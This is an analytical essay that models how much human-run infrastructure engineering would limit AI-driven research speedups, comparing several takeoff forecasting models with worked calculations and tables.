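The strongest argument for early automation is that AI began doing infrastructure work alongside other coding, not after it. Agents were already writing infrastructure code at OpenAI in January, and by August researchers were taking fewer of their technical problems to other people. Diagnosing infrastructure problems involves reading logs, forming guesses and testing them, which agents routinely do for ordinary bugs. If infrastructure work keeps moving to agents, the few months that AI 2027's forecasters allowed for parallel projects and specialization may prove about right.

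The strongest argument that automation will come late concerns the small part of the work that uses the most chips. Everything documented so far involves faults that are common or take little compute to reproduce. Ordinary restart software already handled most of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, so AI would have to handle the three that needed people before it could replace the engineers. No laboratory has reported AI getting a new type of cluster running or preparing a training run of record size. Success at small scale also may not carry over. Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers by a wide margin on an AI safety problem, but the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

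Automation could also come late because of policy, since a laboratory that doesn't trust its agents may forbid them to touch a large run. To outsiders, that laboratory looks the same as one whose agents aren't good enough. The difference matters for a forecast because a laboratory could change the rule in a day if a competitor pulled ahead, but training agents in a missing skill might take months.

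Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many hours people spend on infrastructure, or how long a large run takes to become stable once its code is ready. Comparing both figures from the start and end of 2026 would show whether AI has shortened the wait or only reduced the labour. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a company report on the speed of its progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended removing material from METR's report, arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster.

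## The same human infrastructure share in each model

Without published figures for infrastructure work, a forecaster testing for a bottleneck has to assume a number. The calculations below assume that infrastructure is a share s of all research-engineering work, that people continue to do all the infrastructure work, and that AI does the rest with practically unlimited labour. They use s = 0.10 and s = 0.05, measured as shares of work, not of elapsed time. Each speedup compares a laboratory that has this AI with the same laboratory without AI, holding chips and research taste constant unless the text says otherwise.

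### From a share of work to a gain in labour

By Amdahl's law, labour rises tenfold at s = 0.10 and 20-fold at s = 0.05. METR's simpler model uses the same rule.

This gain depends on engineers moving from coding to infrastructure. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers, of whom 90 write code and 10 look after infrastructure. If all 90 can join the other 10 once AI writes the code, infrastructure gets ten times the staff and the laboratory can launch ten times as many runs. If none of them can, the same 10 people launch the same number of runs. With no substitution between tasks, output in that case doesn't rise, however much code AI writes. Below, "movable" means that every engineer can switch to infrastructure, and "fixed" means that none can.

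In the AI Futures Model, tasks can substitute for one another slightly (ρ = −2). If every task starts with one unit of labour, the gain can be calculated in three steps.

1. AI's tasks get so much labour that their terms in the CES formula fall almost to zero.
2. The infrastructure tasks make up a share s of the total, and each gets g units of human labour. The formula becomes L = (s × g^(−2))^(−1/2), which simplifies to g × s^(−0.5).
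3. In the fixed case g stays at 1, so labour rises by s^(−0.5). In the movable case everyone crowds into the share s, g is 1/s, and labour rises by s^(−1.5).

For s = 0.10, the gain is 32× with movable staff and 3.2× with fixed staff. For s = 0.05, the gains are 89× and 4.5×, respectively.

The formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same result for movable staff and shows how much AI labour counts as "practically unlimited". At ρ = −2 and s = 0.10, total labour rises 11-fold when AI labour is worth ten times the human staff, 31-fold at 100 times and 32-fold at 1,000 times. The last tenfold increase in AI labour adds less than 4% to total labour. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that inference compute, the computing that runs AI workers, loses value for research as it outgrows human labour.

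The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The paper's calibration uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 (ρ of about −0.64), whereas the AI Futures Model uses an elasticity of one third. With the paper's elasticity, the ceiling for s = 0.10 is about 370× instead of 32×.

### From labour to progress in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model next raises labour to the power 0.5, as a penalty for working in parallel, and combines it with experiment compute. AI Futures Project's published range for research with unlimited coding labour implies a weight on compute of about 0.63. With s = 0.10 and movable staff, the arithmetic runs as follows:

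- 32^0.5 = 5.6
- 5.6^(−0.155) = 0.765
- 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.765 = 0.913
- 0.913^(−1/0.155) = 1.8

The next table gives the same steps for all four cases, with a rounder weight of 0.5 as a comparison.

| | s = 0.10, movable | s = 0.10, fixed | s = 0.05, movable | s = 0.05, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per infrastructure task | 10× | 1× | 20× | 1× |
| Coding labour | 32× | 3.2× | 89× | 4.5× |
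| After the parallel penalty | 5.6× | 1.8× | 9.5× | 2.1× |
| Experiment throughput, weight 0.63 | 1.8× | 1.2× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Experiment throughput, weight 0.5 | 2.2× | 1.3× | 2.8× | 1.4× |

The 32× in the first column happens to equal the model's median estimate of AI's contribution to coding at the automated-coder milestone. If that estimate means the equivalent of 32 times as many engineers, a tenth of the work could stay human without changing the speedup at the milestone, as long as staff could move to that work. If it means engineers working 32 times as fast, keeping a tenth of the work human cuts the speedup from 2.9 to 1.8. With fixed staff, the speedup is 1.2 in either case, barely above the 1.1 that the forecasters estimated for early 2026.

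The parallel penalty doesn't fit infrastructure well, because two infrastructure teams launching different runs don't duplicate each other's work as two research teams can. Without the penalty, the speedups for s = 0.10 would be 2.9 with movable staff and 1.5 with fixed staff. But when faults appear one after another and engineers have to wait for each, extra colleagues help less than the square root implies, so it isn't clear whether the penalty should be weaker or stronger.

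### The other three models

In METR's simpler model, the exponent on labour is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If the human share s is 0.10, automation stays at 90%, so labour rises tenfold and progress on the same chips is 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. If s is 0.05, progress is 1.3 to 2.9 times as fast. Kwa allows no substitution between tasks, so automation would not speed up progress if staff could not move from one task to another. His model always lets them move, however.

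Kwa's July note for METR implies a larger effect, because its exponent of 0.55 would turn a tenfold gain in each researcher's productivity into progress 3.5 times faster. Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in units, since the February exponent applies to headcount. If effective labor grows only as the square root of headcount, 0.55 becomes 0.28, which is within the February range. Moving 90 coders into infrastructure increases headcount, so the lower figures suit it better.

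The Full Takeoff Model uses ρ = −0.5 between tasks. The same steps as above give a labour gain of s^(−3) with movable staff and s^(−2) with fixed staff, or 1,000× and 100× for s = 0.10. Some of the model's research tasks need only physical compute. If, for illustration, those tasks have half the weight, unlimited labour could raise research output at most fourfold. With s = 0.10, output rises 3.8-fold with movable staff and 3.3-fold with fixed staff. These figures leave out any parallel penalty.

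AI 2027 has no formula for this step, only the judgement that coding 100 times faster makes research five times faster. One way to get a formula is to apply Amdahl's law, which implies that about 19% of research time gets no faster. If a tenth of the engineering work stays human (s = 0.1), engineering as a whole goes 9.2 times faster instead of 100, and research goes 3.6 times faster instead of five. With s = 0.05, research goes 4.2 times faster. A power law through the same two numbers would give research speedups of 2.2 for s = 0.1 and 2.7 for s = 0.05. For fixed staff, a reasonable stand-in is the product of AI 2027's factors without its gains from switching the cluster between jobs and wasting less compute. That product is 1.8 for any value of s.

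| Speedup on the same chips | No human share | s = 0.10, movable | s = 0.10, fixed | s = 0.05, movable | s = 0.05, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | up to 20 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| METR's simpler model, middle exponent | no limit | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Full Takeoff Model, compute weight 0.5 | up to 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| AI 2027 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

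The first column overstates how much the human share reduces the speedup in the top two rows. In the AI Futures Model, even a million times today's coding labour gives a speedup of only 6, so a laboratory would never get near 20 through coding alone. Comparing 1.8 with the 2.9 from a thousandfold gain in labour is fairer.

With the same infrastructure share of s = 0.10, the models give results between 1.0 and 3.8, mostly because they differ in how far one kind of work can replace another. The Full Takeoff Model loses little because its ρ of −0.5 lets extra code make up for runs that nobody has time to launch. Davidson chose that value for tasks across a whole economy, where it is easier to defend. Within one laboratory, METR's assumption of no substitution is more realistic, because a finished program may have to wait for somebody to set up the cluster. But METR's result of 1.0 is too low,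 because some of the new code would go to small tests that need almost no setup.

Scarce compute can also hide the effect of the human share. If compute and labour can't replace each other at all, as Whitfill and Wu estimated for frontier-sized experiments, extra labour adds nothing when compute is scarce, so relying on people for infrastructure can't make the result any worse. Infrastructure engineers delay progress most in a laboratory with spare chips.

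### Whether coders can become infrastructure engineers

Letting everyone move multiplies labour by 1/s, which is 10 when s is 0.10. Halving s multiplies labour by only 2.8 with movable staff and 1.4 with fixed staff. In the AI Futures Model, a laboratory with fixed staff would have to cut the human share from 10% to 0.1% to gain as much as it would by letting everyone move. Who can do the infrastructure work therefore matters more to a forecast than whether s is 5% or 10%.

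How quickly engineers can move from coding to infrastructure work differs between laboratories. Owen's interviews suggest that the research engineer who writes the code often also gets it running across many chips. When AI takes over this person's coding, they can spend the freed hours on infrastructure immediately. The move is slower where a specialist team brings up new clusters, because someone who has spent five years writing evaluation scripts can't take over a failing network on 10,000 GPUs within a week.

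A laboratory that cannot reassign its existing engineers can still shift its staff towards infrastructure by hiring. Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. If the laboratory with 100 engineers put every new hire into infrastructure, it could go from 10 infrastructure engineers to 100 in just under a year at the first rate, but would need almost seven years at the second. Both estimates assume that enough people with the right experience exist.

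With s at 0.10, retraining one coder in nine for infrastructure work doubles the infrastructure staff. Coding labour then rises 6.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold, and the AI Futures Model's speedup is 1.4 instead of 1.2. However, the laboratory launches fewer runs at first because its experienced engineers have to do the teaching.

AI can also help the infrastructure engineers without replacing them. An assistant that doubled their speed on every task would have the same effect as doubling their number, a speedup of 1.4. If the AI instead took over half of their tasks completely and left them the rest, labour would rise 8.9-fold and the speedup would be 1.5. The second kind of help is better because the engineers spend all their time on the tasks that limit progress. The fall in requests for help with failed experiments at OpenAI is probably a sign of this second kind.

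### If infrastructure automation comes two years late

A permanent human share is an extreme assumption. A milder one is that AI learns infrastructure engineering two years after the rest of coding. Suppose it learns the rest in mid-2028, which was Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's April update, and infrastructure in mid-2030.

If the lag caps the speedup, the laboratory gets the table's lower speedups for s = 0.10 until mid-2030. The forecaster could instead move the milestone to mid-2030. As in the AI 2027 example, this describes the same events, unless the forecaster also postpones the benefits of the AI's code, which would keep progress at the human pace until then.

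The next table measures progress in years of work at the pace people would manage without AI. It uses constant speedups of 2.9 for the AI Futures Model and 5 for AI 2027 once AI does all the engineering. The last column gives the laboratory's delay in reaching any later goal, such as 20 years' worth of progress.

| Treatment of the two years | Speedup | Progress by mid-2030 | Delay to later goals |
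|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Model** | | | |
| No lag | 2.9 | 5.9 years | none |
| Cap, movable staff | 1.8 | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| Cap, fixed staff | 1.2 | 2.5 years | 14 months |
| Milestone and benefits both postponed | 1.0 | 2 years | 16 months |
| **AI 2027** | | | |
| No lag | 5.0 | 10 years | none |
| Cap, movable staff | 3.6 | 7.1 years | 7 months |
| Cap, fixed staff | 1.8 | 3.6 years | 15 months |
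| Milestone and benefits both postponed | 1.0 | 2 years | 19 months |

A two-year lag always causes a delay of less than two years, because the laboratory keeps making progress during it. When staff can move, postponing everything causes nearly twice as much delay as the cap in the AI Futures Model and almost three times as much in AI 2027. When staff are fixed, the cap and the postponement cause nearly the same delay in the AI Futures Model, so a forecaster who thinks clusters need rare specialists can move the milestone with little error.

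Two years of progress at the human pace also takes less than two years when research speeds up. If AI needs two more years of such progress before it can run infrastructure, a laboratory progressing 1.8 times faster gets there in 13 months and reaches later goals only about five months late. With fixed staff, getting there takes almost 20 months, and later goals are delayed by about 11 months.

The cap also affects what else the laboratory can finish before infrastructure engineering is automated. At AI 2027's capped speedup of 3.6, the laboratory completes the four years of human-only work between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher in 13 months, well before mid-2030. It would then have AI with excellent research taste, but people would still be launching its runs. At a speedup of 1.8, the same work takes about 27 months, and infrastructure automation arrives first.

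After the two years, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people only if the share of work that stays human kept shrinking. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the AI labour that a laboratory gets from its chips and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. The paper's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, but both intervals are wide and include values that would not meet the requirement.

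If the human infrastructure share never shrank, the second number would fall to zero and the acceleration would stop. A slowly shrinking share would be much less harmful. If people kept infrastructure work three times longer than the estimate implies, the ceiling would still double about 1.15 times, slightly more than AI labour does. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model of software and hardware research, in which fast enough automation could set off an intelligence explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate.

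However, the estimate of 3.45 comes from METR's time horizons, which are based on software and research tasks with measured human completion times. Those tasks hardly resemble bringing up a new cluster. If infrastructure is the last thing AI learns, infrastructure work limits the overall pace, and 3.45 is too high.

### Ways round the limit

A laboratory short of infrastructure engineers would change its research to need fewer of them. It could run smaller experiments, simplify its large ones, or choose its experiments better.

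Smaller experiments reduce s, because a job on eight GPUs takes almost no infrastructure work. If they let a laboratory drop half of its infrastructure work, s falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the AI Futures Model's speedup rises from 1.8 to 2.1 with movable staff. Smaller experiments also reduce the weight on compute, since each result uses fewer chips. Lowering that weight from 0.63 to 0.44, the low end of the range implied by the forecasters' interval, raises the speedup at s = 0.10 from 1.8 to 2.5 with movable staff, or from 1.2 to 1.4 with fixed staff. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland writes that projects with vast amounts of labour can turn to research that depends less on experiment compute. The model does not include this shift, which is one reason his own forecast of takeoff is faster than the model's. In METR's simpler model, the equivalent change would be a larger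 exponent on labour relative to compute. These estimates assume that the results of small experiments hold for large models, which researchers dispute.

Simpler run designs keep the experiments large but reuse a configuration that already works. Engineers spend less time preparing each run, which lowers s, and the cluster stops less often, which raises the effective supply of compute. But a standard configuration rules out research on algorithms that divide the calculation among the chips in a new way. If standard designs halved the infrastructure work, throughput would rise by 17% with movable staff, or 19% if the same fixed team had half as much to do. The laboratory would benefit only if each run lost less than about 15% of its research value. In the AI Futures Model, that loss would appear as lower research taste, since taste is the only quantity that multiplies the value of a given amount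 of experimentation.

The early sketch in *Pseudocode for the model* comes closest to including this choice, because its simulated teams pick experiments by expected gain per week of human work. If the sketch counted cluster preparation as part of that work, the teams would avoid experiments that needed a lot of preparation, and the bottleneck would make the experiments they ran less valuable instead of creating a queue.

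Better choice of experiments raises research taste directly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure this in *TasteVal*, which sets eight AI research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the experiments on a single GPU, with up to 40 GPU hours per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, reached the same scores with 2.3 times less compute, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

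How much this helps depends on where the 2.3 goes in the formula. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies throughput, so the speedup for s = 0.10 would rise from 1.8 to 4.1 with movable staff and from 1.2 to 2.8 with fixed staff. Jaffe and Sherburn define their figure as a multiplier on compute, and using it that way gives speedups of only 2.6 and 1.7. Either way, good choices could make up for most or all of the loss from fixed staff. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a substitution they call naive. This raised the probability that improving taste alone would cause runaway progress from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

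It is especially uncertain for infrastructure. TasteVal counts GPU hours, and the coding agent launches all the experiments. A model that reached a good score through many short experiments would save compute but require more launches, which would hurt a laboratory that is short of people to set up runs. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback, whereas a large run may give one answer after a month. The models' final scores, which ignore how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, while the compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. For an infrastructure team that can launch only four large runs a month, the slower trend may be more relevant, because the team needs to learn more from each run and gains little from reaching the same result in fewer GPU hours.
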